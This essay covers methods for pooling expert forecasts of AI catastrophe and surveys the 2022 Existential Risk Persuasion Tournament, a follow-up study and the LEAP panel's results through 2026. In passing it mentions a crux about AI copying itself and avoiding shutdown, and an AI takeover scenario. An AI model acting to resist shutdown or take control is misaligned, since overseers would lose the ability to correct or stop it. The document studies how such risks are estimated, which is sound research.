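After a panel answers, the analyst has to combine the estimates into one number. Suppose five experts put the chance of some AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%.

The simplest method is the mean:

Mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The mean of these experts' answers is 66.1% / 5, or 13.2%. It is the right answer for someone who believes that one of the five is correct and has no idea which. It also gives the average of the expected losses that the five would calculate separately. But it depends mostly on the highest answer, 50%, which contributes ten of the 13.2 percentage points. If the lowest answer were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the mean would still be 13.2%.

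The median is the middle answer, here 5%. No single extreme answer can move it far, which protects the panel against a careless or strategic member. The drawback is that it doesn't reflect how far away the other answers are, so it would still be 5% if the top two experts had both said 90%.

A third method pools the odds instead of the probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The analyst multiplies the experts' odds together and takes the nth root, which is the geometric mean:

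Pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where oᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)

The five experts' odds are 1/999, 1/99, 1/19, 1/9 and 1. Their geometric mean is about 1/27.9, or a probability of about 3.5%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds (log-odds) and converting back gives the same result.

The argument for this method starts from the fact that probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of an event whose true probability is 99%. A forecaster can overestimate it by at most one percentage point but can underestimate it by far more, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so errors on that scale are more likely to cancel out. The method also ensures that if new evidence makes every expert triple their odds, the pooled odds triple too.

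Its weakness is that very small estimates can change the result a lot. If the most optimistic expert had said 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the pooled estimate would have fallen from 3.5% to 2.2%. A single answer of zero would make the pooled estimate zero, whatever the other experts said. An analyst using this method therefore needs to know whether experts who write 0.01% mean something different from those who write 0.1%.

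The fourth method, extremizing, takes a pooled estimate and pushes it further from 50%:

Extremized probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

Here p is the pooled estimate and a is a factor the analyst chooses. The formula is the same as multiplying the log-odds of p by a. A factor above 1 makes the estimate more extreme, and a factor below 1 moves it towards 50%. For the five experts, the average log-odds is −3.33. Multiplying by 1.5 gives −4.99, or a probability of about 0.7%.

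| Method | Pooled estimate | After extremizing by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.2% | 5.6% |
| Median | 5% | 1.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 0.7% |

The same five answers can therefore produce a combined estimate of 13.2% or 0.7%, and the choice of factor widens the range further. Baron and colleagues draw their example curve with a factor of 2.5, which would lower the 0.7% estimate to 0.02%.

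Extremizing worked in the tournaments. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) presents a formula with one adjustable parameter, developed using data from over 1,300 experts. The project's most successful method also used extremizing. It averaged log-odds, applied a factor estimated from the data, discounted old forecasts, and gave more weight to people with a record of accuracy or effort. Its pooled forecasts were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time. The 2019 review reports that it beat the simple mean of a control group by as much as 60%, though some of that margin presumably came from better forecasters, the weights and the discounting rather than from extremizing.

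### Why extremizing may not suit AI risk

Baron and colleagues were surprised that extremizing improved even the median, which errors near the ends of the scale should not distort. They attribute this to careful people holding back because they know they are missing information. If everyone on a panel says 60%, each for a different reason, someone who knew all the reasons could be much more confident. The average therefore understates what the group knows.

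Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, use two coins, one fair and one with two heads, to show that the correct pooled forecast depends on whether the forecasters saw the same evidence. Somebody picks a coin at random, and two forecasters estimate the chance that it is the two-headed one. The odds start out even. Seeing the coin land heads doubles them, because heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so a forecaster who has seen one toss land heads says 2/3. If both saw the same toss, the correct pooled answer is still 2/3. If they saw separate tosses that both landed heads, the odds double twice, to 4 to 1, and the correct answer is 4/5, which is also the result of extremizing 2/3 by a factor of 2.

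Because the two forecasts look identical in both cases, an analyst can't tell from the numbers whether to extremize and has to know where the forecasters got their information. Satopää and colleagues conclude that panels need more extremizing when their members are numerous, expert and diverse, and less when members work together, share resources or face a hard problem. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) likewise advises little extremizing for close collaborators and a lot for forecasts from widely different sources.

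Experts on AI risk look more like people who saw the same toss. They read many of the same papers and test results, and have heard each other's arguments for years. When one says 0.1% and another says 50%, they probably disagree about how to interpret this shared evidence. A defender of extremizing could reply that Satopää and colleagues treat two people who use different parts of the same evidence as having different information. An economist and a security engineer might each notice something in a test result that the other misses, so pooling their estimates would combine what each of them knows. But the model Satopää and colleagues use also assumes that every forecaster is well calibrated, which nobody can check for AI catastrophes.

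The standard formula also pushes estimates away from 50%, as if everyone had started from even odds. This can move the estimate of a rare event in the wrong direction. Suppose two experts both start from a base rate of 1%, and each finds separate evidence that raises their estimate to 5%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by about 5.2, so together they imply a probability of about 22%. Extremizing 5% by a factor of 2 instead gives about 0.3%, which is below the base rate. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* describes a method for quantities that avoids this by moving the average away from the value expected before anyone had evidence. An analyst could do the same with probabilities, but would first need a base rate that the panel accepts.

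The tournament researchers could choose their factor by checking which one worked best on hundreds of resolved questions. For AI risk, researchers can check this only on short-run questions, like some of those in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The best factor for those may be wrong for extinction, where the right one could even be below 1. Baron and colleagues found cases where a factor below 1 worked best, and suggest that the original forecasts in those cases were much too extreme. A factor of 0.8 would raise the five experts' pooled estimate from 3.5% to 6.5%.

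## Estimating human extinction: the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The intelligence tournaments found generalists who forecast very well on questions whose answers were known within months. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who helped lead the Good Judgment Project, and his colleagues then asked such people about threats to humanity over the rest of the century, and gave specialists a chance to persuade them. Their Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in 2023.

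The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological threats, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate and 15 on long-run risks in general. The experts were volunteers, and 42% of them had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) relies on the tournament's forecasts and describes how they were collected. Participants first answered alone, then debated in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers next merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second debate. In the fourth and final stage, the merged groups could read another group's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage. They debated 59 questions, or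 172 counting each part separately, and could win prizes for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

Nobody can pay a forecaster in 2022 for being right about 2100. For questions about years after 2030, the organisers therefore used a method that Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, had proposed the year before. It divides skilled forecasters into separate panels and pays each person for predicting the other panel's median answer:

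Penalty = (f − m)²

Here f is the forecaster's answer and m is the other panel's median. The formula is the Brier score with m in place of the outcome, so an organiser can calculate the score the same day.

The method works if each forecaster expects the other panel to study the question carefully and answer honestly, because the forecaster's own careful estimate is then the best prediction of the panel's answer. Karger and colleagues illustrate the danger of settling on a careless answer with three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three agree. They could settle on any of these numbers, because a forecaster who expects the others to give one number loses the prize by giving another. But if the others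 know that one forecaster always does the serious modelling, they can win only by doing it too.

This solution assumes that everyone who does the work arrives at the same number, which isn't true of AI risk. Suppose a forecaster has studied the question and believes that the chance of extinction is 10%, but expects the other panel to say 1%. The forecaster expects a penalty of 0.0081 for answering 10% and none for answering 1%, so the rule rewards hiding a sincere belief. The tournament reduced this problem by asking participants for their own estimates and, separately, for predictions of what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Participants could then state an unusual view without losing money, but no payment depended directly on whether that view was right.

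Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions that they could check within the month, such as the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win $100 prizes for accuracy, measured by the Brier score. Another could win them for forecasts close to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. A lottery chose the winners in the control group. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations from the control group's average, so a more negative number means smaller errors.

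| Group | People | Error of the middle estimate | Error across the full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier score | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People paid to predict the superforecasters' forecasts gave middle estimates as accurate as those of people paid to predict actual events (the Brier group), and both groups did better than the control group. When the researchers scored all five percentiles that people had given, the Brier group had a small but statistically significant lead.

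The result is encouraging, but the test was easier than the tournament in one important way. The 17 superforecasters could win money for predicting the outcomes correctly, so anyone trying to match their forecasts was also trying to predict the outcomes. For extinction by 2100, each panel is predicting the forecasts of another panel that will never see the outcome either.

The method's main weakness is that it cannot penalise an error that both panels make. If both say 1% and the true risk is 10%, every member gets the maximum payment. Something like this happened in a second study by Karger and colleagues, in which two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated US deaths from COVID-19 and how many of them various policies would prevent. The teams could not communicate, yet they ranked the policies in nearly the same order. In early August 2020 their combined median forecast was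 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The actual figure for 2020 was just under 379,000, which was within the range the forecasters considered plausible. But there were 317,000 deaths in the first nine months of 2021, almost three times the forecast for the whole year.

The tournament's designers knew about these limits. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call predictions of other people's forecasts a "silver-standard" measure and advise treating it warily, as an imperfect substitute for checking forecasts against events.

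### The estimates and the failure to converge

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity, and extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. The table gives each group's median estimate for 2100. The experts in each row specialise in that row's subject.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
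| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Knowledge of AI can't easily explain this pattern, so part of the disagreement probably comes from how dangerous people think the world is in general.

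The tournament's group estimates also depend on how the individual forecasts are pooled. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* compares the median, the mean and geometric means of the forecasts, and finds that the highest result is between 12 and 179 times the lowest, depending on the risk. Between 3% and 6% of the answers were exactly zero, mostly from superforecasters, which is a problem for the geometric means because a single zero can make the whole result zero.

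In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters and AI experts estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100 if cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%, while the same people's median for AI-caused extinction without that assumption was 0.225%. The median among the AI experts who answered rose from 2% to 6%. Doubts about whether AI will become that powerful therefore explain some of the superforecasters' low estimates, but the experts' median is still six times higher when both groups assume that it will.

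The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. This is weak evidence that the risks are low, even though these participants had the best scores available. The superforecasters scored better than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts with each other for years. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts. People who assume that others think as they do also score better when their own view happens to be common. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that people strongly worried about AI overestimated how worried others were, but this error is little evidence about the risk from AI itself.

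According to *Astral Codex Ten's The Extinction Tournament*, the tournament was meant to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce good shared predictions. But few participants changed their minds during four months of argument, even though they could earn money by persuading others. In the journal article, Karger and colleagues call this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less puzzling if they were looking for support for their existing beliefs and faced little risk that events would soon embarrass them.

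Participants commenting on the institute's announcement gave more mundane reasons. They recalled comment threads among a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where replies often took more than a week, and said their motivation faded over the months. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. These problems weaken the tournament's evidence that discussion can't bring the two sides together. The obvious next step was a smaller, more intensive study.

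### Eleven against eleven

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The estimates of 25% and 0.1% that Lohn cites come from this study. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all domain experts, and the institute found them through the effective altruism community and staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the work. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, wrote to each other and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

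Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small change came from the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

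Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain much of the gap. The institute also asked participants to look for cruxes, which are questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. Its report gives an example of how a crux works. A participant who puts the risk at 25% thinks there is a 20% chance that the crux comes true. If it does, the participant's estimate drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%. Weighting those two figures by their chances gives 25% again:

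0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

Someone with consistent beliefs can't expect the answer to a crux to raise or lower their forecast on average, but the answer to a good crux changes it a lot.

One of the best cruxes for both sides was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. They add that no single question is likely to do much better, because if two people expected one answer to bring their estimates closer together, they would already disagree less.

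The two sides agreed about more than these figures suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group saw a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. They disagreed mainly about timing. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics also thought that killing everyone would remain difficult. They started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived.

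Because of this disagreement about dates, the estimates for the period up to 2100 differ by more than a hundredfold. A database that stored only those estimates would leave out most of what these 22 people agreed on.

One commenter objected that the definition of catastrophe was too narrow. An AI takeover might leave many people alive and the economy booming, and the commenter expected only about a quarter of AI-caused existential catastrophes to meet the study's definition. The researchers replied that concerned advisers had agreed to the wording, and that they had found it hard to write a clear test for a permanent dystopia. They had also asked for the probability that more than 60% of humanity would die within five years. The two groups' medians were 32% and 1%, a smaller ratio than under the stricter definition but still a large gap. The objection still applies to a bloodless takeover,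 which neither question covers.

The organisers chose people for their extreme views, so the medians do not estimate what experts or superforecasters in general believe. This selection also makes the sceptics' refusal to change their views weaker evidence against the concerned group's arguments than it would be from randomly chosen superforecasters.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the original tournament's 172 questions. It reports the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probabilities both groups had given to the actual results of three tests of language models and of the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal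 level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four outcomes depended on how fast the same kind of system improved, so they are closer to a single surprise than to four independent ones. A single surprise would be two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If the four outcomes were independent, that factor would be about 65.

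Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, but the superforecasters came closer because they expected slower change, which had made their AI forecasts less accurate than the experts'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

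Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose average score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts by about one standard deviation.

Even so, the median forecast was no more accurate than a simple formula that extended the current trend, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a formula that assumed no change. This is partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. As the rare-event problem would suggest, anyone who predicts little change will tend to score well on such questions, so they are a poor test of whether a person can recognise exceptions such as an AI catastrophe.

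The tournament's organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates to trust. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so nobody can yet use these results to choose between the estimates of 0.38% and 3%. Predicting extinction may take different skills from predicting hydrogen prices, or the 38 short-run questions, many of them easy, may measure each person's skill too imprecisely to reveal a modest link.

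The superforecasters' estimate was low partly because they expected slow progress, so the AI results are still a reason to adjust it upwards. But in the survey after the tournament, their median was only 1% even when they assumed powerful AI by 2070, which suggests that faster progress alone would not bring them to the experts' view.

More of the questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AI has reached human-level generality. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The participants made all of these forecasts before ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and have not updated them. The institute has since set up a separate panel that answers questions about AI every month.

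### Did the questions shape the answers?

Before estimating the risk of extinction from AI, participants could read a list of seven earlier forecasts and surveys, four of which gave 5%. A reader of the results suspected that this list partly explained the experts' median of 3%. This is plausible, since Plous found the same kind of anchoring in the nuclear war surveys.

The superforecasters had the same list and their median was 0.38%, which is the best reply to the concern that the list raised the experts' estimates. Many of the experts had also thought about the question for years before they saw the list. But superforecasters may be better at ignoring an anchor, and a list can also hold estimates down. One participant, who put the risk at 22%, suspected that others treated the highest well-known estimates, around 10%, as the most a reasonable person could say. Giving a randomly chosen half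 of the participants a different list, or none, would have shown how much the list affected their estimates.

A second criticism comes from an experiment in the tournament's own report. The researchers surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, they asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X", after showing them ten examples that included the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a newborn will become US president (1 in 10 million). In this format, the median fell by a factor of 750,000 for extinction, to 1 in 15 million, and by a factor of 600,000 for extinction caused by AI, to 1 in 30 million.

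Members of the public evidently had no stable number in mind, and either format could have misled them. Percentages may draw people towards answers between 1 and 99, and the examples may have drawn them towards one in millions. Because the researchers changed the format and added the examples together, the experiment can't separate the two effects. A commenter on the announcement suggested separating them by using rare events expressed as percentages for one group and everyday events expressed as odds for another.

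An employee of the institute replied in a personal capacity that the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible, because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems right, but the size of the effect is still unknown. A tenfold change in participants' answers would be far smaller than the shift in the public's answers, but it would still be larger than the gap between the superforecasters and the experts on extinction caused by AI.

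## Asking the same panel every month: the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The 2022 tournament's forecasts predate ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute designed a later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), to keep its estimates current. LEAP sends the same people a new set of five or six questions about AI roughly every month. The surveys began in June 2025, and the institute announced the panel that November, with plans to continue for at least three years.

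*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts took part in the first three surveys, or waves: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. The institute looked for experts policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers and staff at the leading AI companies.

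Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy and for good written explanations. In the early waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. Together, the three groups wrote 1.7 million words to justify their answers.

The people who accept such an invitation differ from those who decline it. Of the experts who answered the first wave, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those the institute had set out to invite. Only 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18%. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the results hardly changed. That is reassuring, although weighting can correct only for traits the institute measured.

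### What repetition adds

Because the panel is ongoing, the institute can score members' short-run forecasts while they are still answering questions about 2050 and 2100. It plans to test whether the more accurate forecasters hold different views about the long run. The tournament found no such link, but it had only 38 resolved questions. The panel adds several every month, so it should eventually have many more.

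The institute can also connect a change of mind to an event by repeating a question. If panellists answer in October and again in December, it can compare each person's two answers and read the reasons for the second. It has to compare them person by person because the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second. If the more worried experts are the ones who leave, the median estimate of a risk will fall even though nobody has changed their mind.

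Forecasts that an event will happen by a fixed deadline should also fall as time passes without it. Someone who sees a 10% chance of an accident within two years should say about 5% after a year without one, and this is not a change of mind either. The institute planned to start repeating questions in the panel's second year, so the early waves are more like separate surveys than a record of changing opinions.

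The panel's forecasts show how much of the uncertainty is disagreement between experts. For many quantities, experts give a 25th and a 75th percentile as well as a median. Murphy and colleagues used these to attribute 51% of the total variation to differences between experts and 49% to individual experts' own uncertainty. As an example of the disagreement, the median expert said AI will assist 18% of US work hours in 2030, but a quarter of experts said 9% or less and another quarter said 30% or more. Even if discussion led all the experts to the same medians, about half of the total variation would remain because each expert is also uncertain.

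### Wave 9: the risk estimates of mid-2026

The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about large-scale harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results.

One question was about an AI-driven event that meets a fairly low threshold of harm (at least 50 deaths or at least $100 billion in damage) before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters most often expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

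The panel also said when the event would happen if it happened at all. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough overall chance of 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. (The calculation is rough because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.)

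Another question had a far higher threshold, an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people (over 800 million) die within five years. Panellists gave separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The table gives the experts' medians.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Rapid divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
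| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That fits 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is 12.5-fold. The ratio is probably lower for the later years because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. A slow world has no very powerful AI before then but may well get some in 2040, so the two worlds become more alike over time. The 2030 ratio is also the least reliable of the three, because people find it hard to distinguish very small probabilities. If the median expert had rounded 0.08% up to 0.1%, the ratio would have been 10.

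Experts who imagined rapid progress put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The institute divided each person's estimate for AI by the same person's estimate for all causes. The median share was about two-thirds with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. Some panellists explained their high shares by arguing that AI is becoming so involved in everything that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. On that view, "AI-related" could include a war or an epidemic in which AI played a minor part, so two people with the same expectations might give different shares if they read the term differently.

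For cybercrime, the panel forecast the losses that victims report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025.

| Year | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

With rapid progress, experts expected losses in 2031 to be 52% higher than with slow progress, and they saw a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more. These forecasts are cautious, since even the median for rapid progress, a scenario with superhuman AI, is below the existing trend. Reported losses doubled between 2022 and 2025, growing about 27% a year, and would reach about $87 billion in 2031 if that growth continued. The forecast for rapid progress implies growth of about 22% a year, and the one for slow progress about 14%. The experts may have good reasons to expect growth to slow.

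Panellists who know AI well may know little about the details of a particular harm, such as how somebody would make a pathogen. The institute tends to study specific risks in separate projects, for which it can recruit specialists. In July 2025 it published one such study, *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*.

### What conditional estimates can say about cause

The figures for slow and rapid progress are conditional estimates, which assume that a stated scenario comes true. They help show what people disagree about. If two people give very different overall estimates but the same estimate for rapid progress, they disagree about how fast AI will improve rather than how dangerous rapid progress would be.

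A conditional estimate reflects everything that is likely to be true in a world of rapid progress, including whatever made the progress rapid. The drop in the table from 10% to 2% without rapid progress therefore doesn't necessarily mean that rapid progress would cause four-fifths of the risk by 2100.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the risk depends on whether governments are racing each other to build AI, and not on the speed of progress. The chance of catastrophe is 12% with a race and 2% without one. A race occurs in 80% of scenarios with rapid progress and in no scenarios with slow progress. The estimate for rapid progress is then 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 2% = 10%, and the estimate for slow progress is 2%. These match the experts' figures, but slowing AI down without ending the race would not reduce the risk.

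The cybercrime forecasts show some sign of this. The panel expected losses in 2026 to be $6 billion higher if progress up to 2030 is rapid, although the year was nearly half over when they answered. AI systems built in 2029 cannot affect fraud in 2026. Some of the gap could come from faster progress in the second half of 2026, but some probably comes from panelists treating rapid progress by 2030 as evidence that AI was already more useful to criminals than it seemed.

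The panellists' written reasons are more direct evidence that faster progress increases the risk. Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. To estimate the size of this effect, an organiser could specify why progress is slow, such as an earthquake that destroys several chip factories. Because an earthquake has nothing to do with politics or safety rules, a difference between the forecasts for slow and fast progress would mostly reflect speed.

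Conditional estimates are also harder to score. If AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, nobody will learn what cybercrime losses would have been if progress had been slow. The institute may be able to check one column of each table, but it can't check the difference between the columns.

### How a share of votes became a probability

Overall risk depends on how likely each scenario is, and the panel's best-known figure for that resulted from a mistake. In the first wave, the institute asked experts what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress best matched what had happened. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it is an effective collaborator, and in the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people in most fields. The experts' average answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow.

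The report and the institute's announcement presented these numbers as probabilities, so the average expert seemed to give rapid progress a 23% chance. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that panellists had predicted a share of votes, not a probability. A forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that he has a 55% chance of winning the election; he might have a 90% chance.

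A pseudonymous writer, titotal (2025), in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, then worked out what had gone wrong. The institute had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid". A footnote in the report described the answer as the probability that the panel would choose it, and the main text described it as the probability that progress would be rapid. These can be very different numbers. Take a panellist who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress, and who expects 90% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens and 20% to do so if it doesn't. The institute scored answers by squared error, and under that rule the best answer is the average share of votes:

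0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

If the whole panel is certain to vote correctly, the best answer equals the panellist's own probability. Bouchard gave the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. The true share will be close to 0% or 100%, so Bouchard argued that somebody who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should answer 100%. Under squared error, though, the best answer is 51%, which is the probability the institute would want. The institute's method would work well for volcanoes if respondents understood the scoring, but it works badly for AI progress because experts in 2030 are likely to disagree about which scenario they are living in.

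It is also unclear which question people thought they were answering. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and the institute didn't restate the question at the end. One superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. titotal's conclusion that nobody can be sure what the 23% means seems right.

The institute corrected the report and the announcement within about three weeks. The new text says the average expert thinks that 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, defended the design. He argued that a direct question about rapid progress can never be scored, because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether it happened, whereas anyone can count votes. The tournament's reciprocal scoring had a similar purpose. Karger also argued that asking about the group is useful when a panellist is so stubborn that they would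 vote "rapid" whatever happened. None of the report's five main findings depended on this question, which was one of 18.

titotal accepted the last point but replied that this was the question closest to what most readers want to know, namely whether AI will soon transform the world. titotal's remedy is to ask people directly for the probability of each scenario, and then to add a question about the panel's vote that the institute can score. This would cost panellists a few more minutes and is clearly better than choosing between the two.

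The mistake can also affect risk estimates. Suppose, for simplicity, that slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities. Someone who took 23% as the probability of rapid progress would calculate a 3.8% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 from the Wave 9 medians (0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2%). Using 36% instead would give 4.9%.

### The dispute over the three scenarios

Bouchard's original complaint was about the scenarios. Even in the slow one, by the end of 2030 AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a person eight hours, and some homes have robots that make coffee and load the dishwasher. Someone who expected much less progress could not choose "none of these". Bouchard thought the robots alone made the scenario very unlikely, and noted that forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. Calling this much progress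 "slow" might also anchor people's expectations too high.

One of the report's authors replied that the question asked for the best match, so a world with less progress than the slow scenario would still count as slow. Some panellists had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. The author also said that more scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse, and that other questions covered the full range of possibilities.

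The reply addresses the missing option but not the possible anchor. Measuring any anchoring effect would take an experiment, and the institute says it is including tests of question framing in the panel.

Another weakness, exposed by later events, is that each scenario combines abilities that need not arrive together. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from people. By November 2026, AI had gone well beyond that in mathematics. If AI can prove famous theorems in 2030 but still can't unload a dishwasher, two well-informed panellists could reasonably vote for different scenarios.

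### The forecasts that events have caught up with

In its second wave, in 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, and people had solved only one in 25 years. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. OpenAI had released a solution to a third, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September.

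The table gives the Brier score that the median expert's forecast for each deadline would receive if the answer were yes. It also shows the 90th percentile forecast, which a tenth of experts exceeded. The Brier scores use the 0-to-1 scale, on which a forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

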